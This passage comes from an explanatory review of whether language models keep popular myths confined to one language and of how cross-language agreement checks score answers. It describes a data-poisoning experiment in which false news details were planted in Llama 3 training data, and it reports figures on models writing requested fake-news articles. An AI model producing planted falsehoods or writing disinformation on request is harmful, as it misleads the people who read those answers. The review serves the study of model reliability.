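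The best evidence that a falsehood can stay in one language comes from an experiment in which researchers planted falsehoods in training data. In *Learn and Unlearn in Multilingual LLMs Safety*, Lu and Koehn (2024) added a false detail to each of 100 news stories, such as a claim that an exhibition of AI art at the Museum of Modern Art contained subliminal messages. They trained nine copies of Llama 3 8B on the true stories in English and the false ones in a single language, a different one for each copy. Then they asked each copy 100 questions about the false details, in all nine languages.

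When the false stories were in Hausa, the model repeated the false detail in 82 of 100 answers in Hausa and in at most 11 in any other language. A cross-language check would have caught most of these errors. When both the stories and the questions were in widely used languages such as German, French or Russian, the model often repeated the false detail in more than 40 of 100 answers, and many of the errors would therefore have been shared across languages.

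The questions made it easy to repeat the falsehood. One, for example, asked what controversial discovery someone had made about the artworks. A model trained only on the true stories almost never gave the false answer, which suggests that the planted text was responsible. But each false story appeared in 20 versions, all in one language and during one round of training, whereas a popular myth appears in many places over decades, often alongside people disputing it.

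A myth may also persist in one language because the rebuttals are in another. English-language writing about fan death usually explains why the belief is wrong, while Korean text includes many years of sincere warnings. The model's answers in Korean may therefore depend on how well the English corrections carry over. Lu and Koehn tested something similar by training their models to stop producing the false stories. Training on English versions removed about 90% of the false answers in English but only about 55% in the language of the original stories, and more of the same training didn't help. Training in the original language removed 97% of the false answers in that language and slightly increased them in English. This training suppressed answers rather than presenting arguments against them, so the results are only a rough guide to the effect of debunking text.

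The debunking is not always in English, either. Khan, Dogan and colleagues (2026), in *To Lie or Not to Lie?*, collected false claims that fact-checkers had examined in eight regions during 2025, along with true claims from the same sources. They had a language model check each claim against web search results in eight languages. The verdicts were often most accurate in the language of the region the claim came from. For a recent rumour in Nepal, Nepali pages may therefore contain a correction that English pages lack. A model that learned from those pages could be right in Nepali and wrong in English, the reverse of the pattern expected for the fan myth.

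### Why a myth might spread to every language

A model may also work out its answer in much the same way whatever the query language, and put it into that language only at the end. Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) looked for this in LLaMA2-7B and BLOOM-560M, two older open models, in *Lost in Multilinguality*. A language model processes text in a series of steps called layers, and they used a technique called the logit lens to see which words the model would favour if it stopped at a given layer. They asked about simple facts, such as the capitals of countries, in 12 languages for LLaMA2 and 7 for BLOOM.

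LLaMA2 first processed the type of fact requested. It retrieved the answer from about layer 12 to layer 28 of 32, and switched to the query language only in the last layers. In the middle layers, its internal states for the same question in English and in another language had a cosine similarity of around 0.8, where 1 means identical directions. BLOOM went through the same stages.

If a myth is stronger than its rebuttal in those middle layers, the error would probably appear in every language. If the rebuttal is stronger, the model may reject the myth in Korean too, regardless of how many Korean warnings were in its training data.

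The final switch can itself produce a disagreement. When someone asked LLaMA2 in Chinese for the capital of Canada, the middle layers favoured "Ottawa", in English, but the model answered "Toronto" in Chinese. This can happen even if Chinese speakers have no false belief about Canada. It is one case of the general gap that the second row of the fan example is meant to remove.

Researchers have also asked which language a model uses internally. For LLaMA2, whose training text was 89.7% English, the middle and later layers mostly favoured English words even when the question was in Chinese. Wang and colleagues note that this agrees with earlier work, which concluded that LLaMA2 uses English as an intermediate language. For BLOOM, whose training text was only 31.3% English, the layers favoured a mixture of English, French, Spanish, German and other languages. Wang and colleagues conclude that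 these models work in a shared space of concepts that needn't match any one language.

If English dominates that shared space, English-language myths should spread to other languages more than Korean ones do. Lu and Koehn saw this with planted news, where false stories in English spread to other languages more than those in any other language did. The check may therefore work poorly on myths like those in TruthfulQA, which come mostly from English speakers. It may work better for someone who asks in Korean and then checks the answer in English.

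Choosing languages also involves a trade-off. In the planted-news experiment, falsehoods spread least when the model knew one of the languages poorly. Pairing English with Hausa might therefore avoid more shared errors than pairing English with French, but the model would also get more questions wrong in Hausa simply because it knows the language less well, which would raise more false alarms. Models have improved greatly since Llama 3 8B and LLaMA2, and a better command of small languages could reduce the false alarms but could also help falsehoods spread between languages.

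### Indirect evidence from cultural questions

For *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, Jain and Chopra (2026) wrote 20 requests for advice on subjects such as health and business, none of which mentioned a culture. They gave the requests to five models in English, Chinese, Hindi, Brazilian Portuguese, Swahili and Hebrew, translated the non-English answers into English, and had a judge model identify which culture each answer reflected. For most answers, the judge picked the culture associated with the query language. So the query language can influence which culture a model draws on even when the question doesn't mention one.

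They also gave one model, Qwen3-14B, more than 750 factual questions about 29 regions in the same six languages. Its accuracy differed between languages by far more than chance would explain (p ≈ 0.00000001). As a control, they added different random strings of characters to the questions. Accuracy did not differ significantly from one string to another (p = 0.80), so the model probably wasn't just reacting to small changes in the prompt. But accuracy would also differ between languages if the model understood Swahili badly, so the test doesn't show that people get better answers about a place in the language spoken there.

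In *When English Rewrites Local Knowledge*, Hasan, Naswan and colleagues (2026) found a difference that poor command of the local language can't easily explain. Their dataset, CulturalNB, has 717 questions about Bengali culture in both Bangla and English. They measured how often a model replaced a local reference with a more widely known one, first when given only the question and then when also given a passage containing the answer. The table gives the percentage of such replacements for four of the nine models, according to a judge model from OpenAI.

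| Model | Bangla, question only | English, question only | Bangla, with passage | English, with passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 21.3 | 43.0 | 26.0 | 60.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.2 | 61.6 | 27.5 | 78.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31.9 | 61.3 | 28.1 | 72.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 39.8 | 70.6 | 34.8 | 75.0 |

When given only the question, all nine models made more replacements in English than in Bangla. A second judge model, from Mistral, also counted more replacements in English, but its rates were higher and the gaps between the languages were smaller. For Llama 4 Maverick, the second judge's rates were 79.4% in Bangla and 80.1% in English.

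The last column shows that, by the OpenAI judge's count, the English rate went up for every model, even though the passage contained the answer and the instructions told the model to rely on it. Hasan and colleagues take the persistence of the gap as evidence that English steers models towards globally dominant accounts even when the passage provides the local one. Alternatively, the judges may sometimes have counted an ordinary English description of a Bengali custom as a replacement for its Bangla name. A human evaluator could have helped to settle this, but the one in the study assessed only Bangla answers, which came from two of the models and were produced without the passage. A model can also replace a local reference with a global one without endorsing a myth.

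*MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much local knowledge recent models still lack. It has 1,064 questions that native speakers wrote from local sources in 11 languages. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of 21 models, with 67.9% correct and 29.6% wrong. GPT-5.5 got 55.1% right and 43.2% wrong. Claude Opus 4.7 got only 39.5% right, but it did not commit to an answer on 38.8% of the questions and got 21.7% wrong.

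Each model answered each MSQA question only in its original language. A wrong answer to a Thai question may mean that the model lacks the fact altogether, or that it could have given the fact in English. Asking the same questions in English would distinguish the two, though questions about obscure Thai customs would still be a poor test for popular misconceptions.

### No direct test of local myths found

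A limited search of research papers found no study that tests whether the same models endorse local myths in both the local language and English. One may exist, but for now the claim that models confine popular myths to one language rests on evidence about planted news and cultural knowledge.

Some studies have a similar design but measure something else. Khan and colleagues measured how often models comply with requests to write articles about false claims. They translated a set of 440 requests, called GlobalLies, into eight languages and compared compliance by the claim's region and the query language. Llama 3.3 70B wrote 69% of the requested articles about Nigeria when asked in English and all of them when asked in Nepali. For claims about Cameroon, GPT-4o complied 77% of the time in English, 93% in French and 100% in Urdu.

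These figures measure how often a model writes a falsehood on request, not whether it would answer that the claim is true. The same model may write a fake news story and, in another conversation, correctly answer that the event never happened. The pattern also doesn't seem to reflect local belief, since the Cameroonian claims came from French-language sources but GPT-4o complied most often when the requests were in Urdu. Uneven training in refusing requests seems a more likely explanation.

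*Hermit Kingdom Through the Lens of Multiple Perspectives* (2025) comes closer to testing belief, because it asks ChatGPT-3.5 in English, Chinese and Korean about a false rumour that Kim Jong Un had died or fallen critically ill. In the English examples, the model mostly replied that it had no up-to-date information. That is a reasonable answer about breaking news, but it reveals little about how a model treats an old, popular belief. Palnitkar and colleagues translated questions about real cancer myths, but those myths are not local to India.

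The closest match is *Nunchi-Bench* (Kim and Lee, 2025), which put 247 questions about 31 Korean superstitions to the same models in Korean and English. One of the superstitions is that sleeping with a fan on can cause death. When Kim and Lee gave 33 Koreans in their twenties that sentence with "fan" left out, all 33 filled it in. They could know the saying without believing it, and a model can likewise complete the saying without asserting that it is true.

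Nunchi-Bench includes 31 four-option questions about which superstition Koreans hold. Gemini 2.5 Pro got all of them right in both English and Korean, so its knowledge of what Koreans believe is not confined to Korean. Among the older models, Llama 3 8B got 22 right in English and 11 in Korean, while HyperCLOVA X, a Korean company's model, got 21 right in English and 27 in Korean. The direction of the gap depends on the model, which is a good reason to include a comparison set.

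Another part asks for advice without naming the superstition, for instance whether to write a friend's name in red on a birthday cake. In Korea, a name in red ink is supposed to bring death. An answer earns two points if it mentions the relevant superstition, and the highest possible total is 184. Claude Opus 4 scored 44 in English and 105 in Korean when the friend's nationality was left out, and 116 and 132 when the friend was described as Korean. Either asking in Korean or mentioning the friend's nationality in English therefore made the model much more likely to bring up a Korean superstition.

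This fits the idea that Korean questions elicit Korean beliefs, but a model can mention a belief without endorsing it. Under the scoring rules, "some Koreans believe that a name in red brings death" and "writing her name in red could bring about her death" could both earn two points. These rules reward respect for a superstition, whereas a test of myths would need to record whether the model presents it as true. *Unmasking the Factual-Conceptual Gap in Persian Language Models* (2026) also uses superstitions to test cultural understanding.

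To turn Nunchi-Bench into a test of myths, researchers would have to rewrite its questions to ask whether a fan can kill or whether eating seaweed soup makes someone fail an exam. They would also have to drop some topics, such as how much money to give at a funeral, which is a matter of custom and not a factual claim, and add a matching set of English-language myths. Even with all 31 topics, the confidence interval around the 10 points in the fan example would extend nearly 30 points on each side. HalluQA and JTruthfulQA could supply Chinese and Japanese myths for a larger study, once someone had translated them and checked that each myth is less common among English speakers.

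## Asking in several languages and scoring the agreement

To run a cross-language check, a researcher needs a rule that turns the answers into a score. Ding and colleagues provide one in Rowen, their question-answering system. Its cross-language module uses English as the first language and Chinese as the second, and works as follows:

1. The model answers the user's question in English. This is the answer to be checked.
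2. The model writes *k* rewordings of the question. Ding and colleagues set *k* to 6.
3. The model translates each rewording into Chinese.
4. The model answers every rewording in English and every translation in Chinese.
5. A judge model, here the same model again, compares each English answer with its Chinese counterpart. It marks the pair 1 if they are equivalent and 0 if they are not.
6. The system averages the marks. If the average is below a threshold of 0.6, it flags the first answer and searches the web for evidence to correct it.

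As a formula, the score is

Z = (1/k) × [C(P₁, P′₁) + C(P₂, P′₂) + … + C(Pₖ, P′ₖ)],

where P is an English rewording with its answer, P′ is the Chinese version with its answer, and C is the judge's mark.

Here is how the rule might work on the goldfish myth. The answers are invented, and the Chinese ones appear in translation.

| Rewording | English answer | Chinese answer | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
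| How long does a goldfish's memory last? | Three seconds | Several months | 0 |
| How long can a goldfish remember something? | Three seconds | Months | 0 |
| What is the memory span of a goldfish? | Three seconds | About three seconds | 1 |
| For how long do goldfish retain memories? | Three seconds | At least three months | 0 |
| How soon does a goldfish forget things? | Within a few seconds | After seven seconds | 1 |
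| Do goldfish remember things for long? | No, only seconds | Yes, for months | 0 |

Two of the six pairs match, so the score is 2/6, or 0.33, and the system flags the answer. Whether the fifth pair matches depends on how strict the judge is. The usual Chinese version of this myth gives fish a seven-second memory, and a strict judge might treat that as a different answer from "a few seconds". If the model always repeated each language's version of the myth, only a strict judge would catch the error.

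The score leaves out the first answer, which is the one the user wants to check. For each rewording of the question, it compares the English answer with the Chinese one, so the first answer could differ from all of them and still pass. It also doesn't compare answers across rewordings, so a model that switched between "seconds" and "months" from one rewording to the next would score 1 if it made the same switches in both languages. Comparing the first answer with each Chinese answer as well would fix the first problem and much of the second.

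### How many rewordings and which languages

Each extra rewording requires a translation, two answers and a judgment, but it makes the score depend less on any single mistake. Suppose both languages give the same correct answer, but the judge wrongly marks 20% of matching pairs as different. With one pair, the false alarm rate is 20%. With six pairs and a threshold of 0.6, a false alarm needs at least three mistakes, which happens about 10% of the time if the mistakes are independent. If the judge errs on 10% of pairs, using six pairs instead of one lowers the rate from 10% to 1.6%. But a word that the model mistranslates every time will affect all six pairs, and more rewordings won't help. Ding and colleagues found that going from four rewordings to six helped noticeably, and that adding more than six helped little.

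Ding and colleagues also compared three second languages on TruthfulQA. After Rowen revised the flagged answers, a judge model rated 50.6% of the final answers truthful with German, 52.3% with French and 57.4% with Chinese. They attribute the difference to cultural distance from English. That is plausible, but the figures also include the effect of the web searches. If the model's weaker Chinese produced more disagreements, it also triggered more searches, which alone could have improved the answers. Comparing the precision and recall of the flags in each language would be a better test.

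Asking a question in more languages seems to produce more new answers than repeating it in one language. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* tests this on facts from the database Wikidata. At least one answer was right for 86% of the questions when a model worked through each question once in each of 13 languages, compared with 76% when it worked through each question 13 times in the original language. *When Languages Disagree* (2026) reports a similar pattern for models that act as judges. Neither result concerns misconceptions, and a correct answer among the 13 is useful only if someone can recognize it.

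More languages also increase the chance of a false alarm. If five added languages each wrongly contradict 5% of correct English answers, independently of one another, a rule that flags any disagreement will flag 23% of those answers. The rule therefore needs a definition of how much disagreement counts. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (2026) defines three options. Suppose a question is asked in five languages, and the answer is "months" in three, "three seconds" in one and "seven seconds" in one.

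- *Soft consistency* is the share of language pairs that agree, here 3 of 10, or 0.3.
- *Hard consistency* is 1 if all the languages agree and 0 otherwise, here 0.
- *Mode frequency* is the share of languages that give the most common answer, here 0.6.

None of these scores depends on which answer is true. If three languages gave "three seconds" and two gave "months", the mode frequency would still be 0.6.

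### Who translates, and in which language the model reasons

Having the model translate its own questions takes little extra work and is possible for any question a user types, but the Chinese version may differ slightly in meaning. Rowen's judge may miss the difference because its instructions mention only one question and two answers. A correct answer to a mistranslated question can then cause a false alarm. If the set of questions is fixed, the translations are worth checking in advance. Wang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo translate question templates into 16 languages, then inspected them by hand or had them translated back into English. Back-translation catches many changes of meaning, but it can miss an ambiguous word that happens to translate back correctly.

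The language a model reasons in also matters. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026) reports that this reasoning drifts towards English even when the question is in another language. If a model translates a Chinese question and reasons in English, the check becomes more like asking twice in English, and an English-language myth may appear in both answers.

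In *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, models that reasoned in the query language answered 62% of the Wikidata questions correctly, and their answers agreed across query languages 58.5% of the time. When they could choose the language of reasoning, accuracy rose to 71% and agreement to 70.8%. Letting the model choose is therefore better when the main goal is correct answers, but keeping the reasoning in the query language is probably better for finding myths confined to particular languages, because the check relies on differences between languages.

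One way to keep a model's reasoning in the language of the question is to start its response with a word in that language, such as "D'accord" for French. In *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization*, this worked with a specially trained model for ten languages, though not fully for Swahili. To check that it worked, a researcher can identify the language of each sentence of the reasoning, as *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) does. This isn't possible when the company that runs the model hides the reasoning.

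An answer can still be useful when it isn't in the language of the question. In *When Language Shapes Thought* (2025), Llama 3 models mostly replied in English to Chinese and Korean questions, yet they did better on those questions than on the same questions translated into English. The language of the question therefore affected what the models recalled even when they replied in English.

### Free answers or multiple choice

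With multiple-choice questions, a program can compare the chosen options without a judge. But a model that would give the myth in answer to an open-ended question may choose the truth when both are listed, so multiple choice can hide errors that a user would see.

Some multiple-choice answers also match by chance. The usual correction is Fleiss's kappa,

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ),

where Pₒ is the observed share of matching pairs and Pₑ is the share expected by chance. Suppose a set asks whether various myths are true, and 80% of the answers in every language are "no". Two unrelated answers would then match 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. An observed agreement of 84% sounds high, but κ is only (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5.

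Free answers avoid these problems but are harder to compare. Comparing only the first piece of each answer is unreliable. When Wang and colleagues asked BLOOM in Chinese which continent Vinson Massif is on, it answered "South America" instead of "Antarctica". Both names begin with the same character in Chinese, so a program that compared only the first piece would have marked the answer correct.

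A judge model can compare whole answers, but its reliability varies. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested five models as judges in 25 languages. The judges' verdicts agreed poorly from one language to another, with an average κ of about 0.3, and were least consistent in languages with little training text. Other tests compared judges with people:

- In *Shared Doubt* (2026), GPT-4.1 agreed with native speakers on 90.3% of answers in six languages, with the weakest chance-corrected agreement in Japanese.
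- In *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026), a judge agreed with human raters on 81.5% of answers in the requested language but on only 74.3% of those in another language.

In these two tests, judges decided whether an answer was correct. A cross-language check requires a judge to decide whether answers in two languages mean the same thing, so the tests are only a rough guide to how well it would do. English results are not a safe substitute either. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes an Arabic evaluation that relied on 85% agreement in an English test and compared none of its Arabic judgments with human ones. Before using a judge, a researcher should have someone who reads both languages mark perhaps 100 pairs of answers, including some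 where both are wrong in different ways.

### Setting the threshold with few labeled answers

With six pairs, the score can take only seven values, from 0 to 1 in steps of one sixth. A threshold of 0.6 therefore flags an answer when three or fewer pairs match, as would a threshold of 0.55 or 0.65.

Ding and colleagues tried several thresholds on TruthfulQA and got the best final answers at 0.6. Their main results also come from TruthfulQA, so those results may be somewhat optimistic. The best threshold was 0.8 for another version of the check, which compares two models instead of two languages. There is little reason to expect 0.6 to suit a different model or pair of languages.

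Ideally, a researcher would choose the threshold on a separate set of questions whose answers people have already marked as right or wrong. When few such questions are available, the researcher can instead base the threshold on how many answers someone has time to check. A user with time to look up 20 of 100 answers can check the 20 with the lowest agreement scores. This requires no labels, but it gives no estimate of how many of those 20 are wrong.

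To limit false alarms, a researcher can also take easy questions that the model answers correctly in English and pick the highest threshold that flags no more than, say, 5% of them. A small set gives only a rough estimate of the false alarm rate. Even if none of 50 correct answers is flagged, the true rate could be as high as 6%. Easy questions are also often simpler to translate than questions about myths, so the false alarm rate on myths will probably be higher than the estimate.

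*Verify when Uncertain* (2025) describes a method that first checks whether a model's answers agree with each other. It uses two thresholds to accept or flag the clear cases and sends the rest to a second check with another model. Answers that score 3 or 4 out of 6 could similarly be checked in a third language. But if the target is popular myths, the first stage shouldn't use only one language, because a myth that the model repeats consistently would pass.

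### Measuring agreement over a whole set of questions

Rowen's score applies to a single question. Researchers compare models or pairs of languages using measures that cover a whole set of questions. Most of these measures were designed for facts rather than misconceptions.

The simplest is the *overlap of correct answers*, which Wang and colleagues used:

overlap = questions right in both languages / questions right in at least one.

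In the earlier example of 1,000 questions in English and Hindi, the model got 550 right in both languages, 300 right in only one, and 150 wrong in both. The overlap is 65%, which is the 550 questions it got right in both languages divided by the 850 it got right in at least one. The 150 questions it got wrong in both don't affect this figure, so the overlap would be the same whether the model repeated one myth in both languages, which a comparison of the answers would miss, or gave two different wrong answers, which the comparison would catch.

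Qi, Fernández and Bisazza (2023), in *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, proposed *RankC* to include wrong answers as well. Each question comes with a list of N possible answers, usually about ten, which the model ranks by probability in each language. For every position *j*, P@j is the share of the top *j* answers that the two languages have in common. The score for the question is

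w₁ × P@1 + w₂ × P@2 + … + w_N × P@N,

where each weight w_j is proportional to e^(−j) and the weights add up to 1. RankC is the average over all questions.

In their example, the model has to name the original language of *The Godfather*. Its top three answers are Italian, English and Russian when asked in English, and Italian, Russian and English when asked in Spanish. The two lists have the same first answer, share one of their top two, and contain the same three answers overall, so the score is 0.67 × 1 + 0.24 × ½ + 0.09 × 1 = 0.88. The film is in English, so the score is high even though the model's top answer is wrong in both languages.

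Averages of RankC are also hard to interpret. Qi and colleagues call two languages highly consistent at about 0.63, which is the weight RankC gives the first position when there are ten candidates. A question scores at most 0.37 if the top answers differ and at least 0.79 if they match, because a shared top answer also counts towards every later position. An average of 0.63 could therefore mean that the top answers matched on between 41% and 80% of the questions. For a cross-language check, the share of matching top answers is more useful. RankC also requires a list of possible answers and access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

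For free answers, Xing, He and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Knowledge-based Cross-lingual Inconsistency in Large Language Models*, proposed the *semantic consistency score*, or xSC. A program called LaBSE turns each answer into a list of numbers, a vector, so that sentences with similar meanings in different languages get similar vectors. The score is

xSC = average of cos(v, v′),

where v and v′ are the vectors of the answers to the same question in two languages, and the average covers all questions and pairs of languages. A cosine of 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction.

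Across 12 languages, GPT-3.5 had an xSC score of 0.706 and Llama 2 7B had 0.577. The correct answers scored only 0.849, so even perfect agreement falls well short of 1. Two answers can also have similar vectors even if they disagree. "A fan can kill you" and "a fan cannot kill you" are nearly identical but contradict each other, so xSC is a poor choice for myths.

Xing and colleagues added two companion measures:

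- *Accuracy consistency*, or xAC, scores each answer by its overlap in spelling with the correct one. It then measures how closely the scores in two languages rise and fall together across questions, using a rank correlation.
- *Timeliness consistency*, or xTC, does the same for questions whose answers change, and gives outdated answers lower scores. GPT-3.5, for example, correctly placed Lionel Messi at Paris Saint-Germain in English but still at Barcelona in Chinese.

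The combined score, xC, is the harmonic mean of all three measures. GPT-3.5 scored 0.552. Both companion measures require known correct answers, so they can be used to evaluate a model but not to flag errors when the truth is unknown. A rank correlation also ignores overall accuracy, so a model could do much worse in Korean than in English and still score well if the same questions were hard for it in both. If a model answered every question correctly, xAC would be undefined, because a correlation requires variation.

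### Separating agreement from accuracy

Agreement rises with accuracy even if nothing else about the model changes. A model that answers 60% of questions correctly in each of two languages must be right in both on at least 20% of them. At 90% accuracy the minimum is 80%, and at 100% the answers always agree. A newer model may therefore look more consistent simply because it is more accurate.

Agreement across languages and accuracy can also move in opposite directions. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models*, Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of training models to agree across languages. One method trains a model to prefer its English answer wherever the other language differs. On translated exam questions, it raised the RankC of a small Gemma 3 model by 5.3 points but lowered its accuracy by 3.8 points.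 Such training could also spread English-language myths to a model's answers in other languages, and a cross-language check would then no longer detect them.

*Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, published in June 2026, describes a test that takes accuracy into account. The test sorts answer pairs into three groups (both right, one right, and both wrong) and compares how often the answers in each group agree under an old and a new method of asking. The figures below are invented.

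| Group | Share of pairs, old method | Share of pairs, new method | Agreement within group, old method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 45% | 65% | 100% |
| One right | 25% | 20% | 0% |
| Both wrong | 30% | 15% | 30% |

Under the old method, total agreement is 45 + 0 + 9 = 54%. If the new method changed only accuracy, agreement within each group would stay the same, and the total would be 65 + 0 + 4.5 = 69.5%. If the observed total is 74%, the change in accuracy does not explain the remaining 4.5 points.

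The old method asked for the answer directly in the query language, and answers agreed 49.8% of the time. The new method had the model work through each question in 13 languages and combined the results, which raised agreement to 74.1%. Greater accuracy alone would have raised it to 68.1%, so it accounts for about three quarters of the increase and leaves 6 points unexplained. The researchers found this remainder highly significant (p < 0.001), but the p-value probably overstates the certainty because one question asked in 13 languages produces up to 78 pairs of answers, which are not independent.

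The paper presents the extra 6 points as an improvement because users benefit from getting the same answer in every language, but they may be a drawback for detecting errors. When a question has one correct answer, two right answers always agree and a right answer never agrees with a wrong one. Unless the judge makes mistakes, any extra agreement must therefore come from shared errors, where both answers are wrong and match. In the invented example, wrong answers would have to match 60% of the time instead of 30%. Anyone comparing two versions of the check should report agreement separately for pairs in which both answers are wrong, where a lower figure is better.

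## Telling a stable difference from random variation

A model can give different answers to the same question even in one language. Suppose half of its English answers and half of its Portuguese answers include the claim that goldfish have a three-second memory. An English answer and a Portuguese answer will then disagree half the time, although the model behaves identically in both languages. The disagreement does suggest that the answer is uncertain, but asking a few more times in English would reveal this without translation.

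A cross-language check adds information when it finds a *stable difference*, meaning that the model's most frequent answer differs between languages even after many samples. If the model nearly always says "three seconds" in English and "months" in Portuguese, repeating the question in English would reveal little. One answer per language can't distinguish a stable difference from random variation. Similarly, *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) recommends treating correctness as a distribution over equivalent wordings of a question, because average accuracy can hide answers that change with the wording.

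### How much of the difference between languages is random

In *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025) studied this question at Google DeepMind. They call the language in which a fact is documented the source language, and any other language a target language. For example, they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash when Kreeda Bharti was established, which only the Hindi Wikipedia covers. The model reliably gave the right year, 1992, in Hindi but was often wrong in Hebrew.

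There are two possible explanations. The model may be unable to use the Hindi fact in Hebrew, or may not recognise the name, in which case its Hebrew answers would be guesses unrelated to 1992. Piratla and colleagues call this *biased error*. Or the model may be able to use the fact in Hebrew, but with less confidence, so that its answers scatter around 1992, perhaps by thirty years either way. They call this *unbiased error*. When they collected a hundred answers per language, the answers in the target languages varied widely but centred on the Hindi answer.

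Their mathematical model gives each possible answer *k* a score z_k. The probability that the model gives that answer is

e^(αz_k) / (e^(αz₁) + e^(αz₂) + … + e^(αz_m)),

where *m* is the number of possible answers and a larger scale α concentrates the probability on the top answer. With unbiased error, the target language has the same scores as the source language but a smaller α. With biased error, it has different scores and a different top answer. Each question falls into one group or the other for a given model, and π is the share of questions with unbiased error.

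Suppose there are two possible answers and the model gives the top one 90% of the time in the source language. If α is half as large in the target language, the odds fall from 9:1 to 3:1, so the model gives the same answer 75% of the time. If we sample one answer in each language, the two will disagree 30% of the time, even though the top answer is the same in both languages and there is no stable difference.

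Piratla and colleagues prove three propositions about this model:

1. With biased error, the chance that an answer in one language matches an answer in the other approaches zero as response variance falls towards zero.
2. With unbiased error, that chance rises as response variance falls.
3. With unbiased error, a model that is more consistent in the source language must also reach a higher minimum consistency in the target language.

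For the third proposition, let *s* be the share of source-language answers that match the top answer, and let γ be the target α divided by the source α. The share in the target language is then at least

1 / (1 + (m − 1)^(1−γ) × ((1 − s)/s)^γ).

With ten possible answers and γ = 0.5, a share of 90% in the source language guarantees at least 50% in the target language, and 99% guarantees at least 77%.

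None of this depends on whether the top answer is true. If a model repeats a myth in 99% of its English answers and the error is unbiased, it will mostly repeat the myth in the other language too, producing a shared error. A cross-language check can therefore catch a consistently repeated myth only if the question belongs to the biased group.

### The ten-sample experiment

The first two propositions suggest testing for bias by reducing the variance of the responses. If the languages then agree more, the error was unbiased, and if they agree less, it was biased. Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls the randomness of the output, reduces variance, but it also changed the answers themselves. At temperature zero, Gemini dated Kreeda Bharti to 1986 every time, while its answers at the default temperature averaged 1991.7. Piratla and colleagues therefore left the temperature alone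 and reduced variance by combining ten answers to each question.

They used two datasets:

- **ECLeKTic** has about 5,500 examples in 12 languages. The questions come from Wikipedia pages that exist in only one language, and translators put them into the others.
- **Mixed-language MMLU** consists of multiple-choice exam questions. In the altered version, the answer options appear in several languages, so a question about the capital of France might list Rome in Korean and Madrid in Japanese. The researchers used about 2,000 examples and compared the original questions with the altered ones.

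The experiment covered Gemini, GPT-5 and DeepSeek models. For ECLeKTic, a program turned each answer into a vector, and the researchers measured the distance between the average source vector and the average target vector. For MMLU, they compared how often the model chose each of the four options. On both datasets, the distance shrank steadily as they combined more answers.

The researchers estimated π at about 0.9 for ECLeKTic and 0.95 for MMLU, so only about 5% to 10% of items in these datasets could produce a disagreement that persists across repeated samples. Some of those may be dataset errors. When they looked at a few of the remaining cases, they found mistranslations, such as the festival name "Rock Basement" translated as "Rock Cellar" in Chinese.

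Suppose 10 of 100 questions have a stable difference. On the other 90, the model gives the same top answer 80% of the time in each language and one alternative the rest of the time. With one answer per language, about 29 of those 90 questions will produce a disagreement by chance, nearly three times the number of stable differences. Taking the most frequent of ten answers in each language reduces the 29 to about 4.

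Other results support the conclusion that most of the difference is random. About 18% of ECLeKTic questions ask for a year, which a program can compare without a judge model. On these questions, a model's answers agreed across languages more often when its answers in the source language were more consistent. In another test, putting five translations of each question into a single prompt reduced the gap between source and target accuracy from 10.9 to 3.1 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 6.0 to 3.4 for GPT-5. But the translations may also have helped the models recognise obscure names. In a separate test of Gemini 2.0 models, keeping names in their source-language form recovered 60% to 70% of the lost accuracy.

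The estimates of π are rough. The ECLeKTic measure averages the answers from eleven target languages, so it could miss a stable difference that occurs in only one of them. It also relies on vectors, which can miss contradictions. In the MMLU figure, a question with different top answers adds only the probability that the original top answer lost, which may be well below 1. If it typically adds 0.5, about 10% of the questions have different top answers, not 5%. With ten samples, some chance differences can also remain, which would make π look too low.

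### Why misconceptions may be different

Nobody seems to have measured how common stable differences are for misconceptions. ECLeKTic covers facts documented in one language, so text in the other languages is unlikely to contradict them. For example, there is no popular Hebrew belief about when Kreeda Bharti was founded. By contrast, Korean and English text contradict each other about electric fans, and contradictions like this could make stable differences more common for misconceptions. But myths that are popular everywhere could make them rarer, because the model would repeat the same myth in every language.

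Piratla and colleagues don't know why answers vary more in the target language. They ask whether contradictions between languages in the training text could be a cause. If so, a model trained on both Korean warnings and English corrections might give inconsistent answers in both languages, instead of one consistent answer in Korean and a different one in English. Checking a single language would then be enough to expose the myth.

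There is also evidence that knowledge can fail to transfer between languages for reasons other than random variation. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, trained bilingual models from scratch on ordinary text mixed with 2,048 invented facts, such as that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles. They then measured how much training on a fact in one language helped the model answer in the other, as a percentage of the benefit from training on it in the language of the question. In a 360-million-parameter model, this was 0.9% for English and Arabic and 1.9% for English and Russian. In a 7-billion-parameter model, it was 5.9%. They recorded which option the model rated most likely, so random sampling can't explain the failures.

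They also trained models on two copies of English with identical grammar but separate vocabularies. Almost nothing the models learned in one copy carried over to the other, which suggests that separate vocabularies alone can be a barrier to transfer.

These models were much smaller than the ones in the Google study, and larger models shared more knowledge between languages. Falsehoods also spread from one language to another much more easily in Lu and Koehn's planted-news experiment, which started from a model that had already been trained. Stable differences may therefore be more common in small models. Even in those, whatever keeps a Korean myth out of the English answers could also keep an English correction out of the Korean ones. The check would still work only if the model had learned the truth in one of the two languages.

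### Measuring the two kinds of variation

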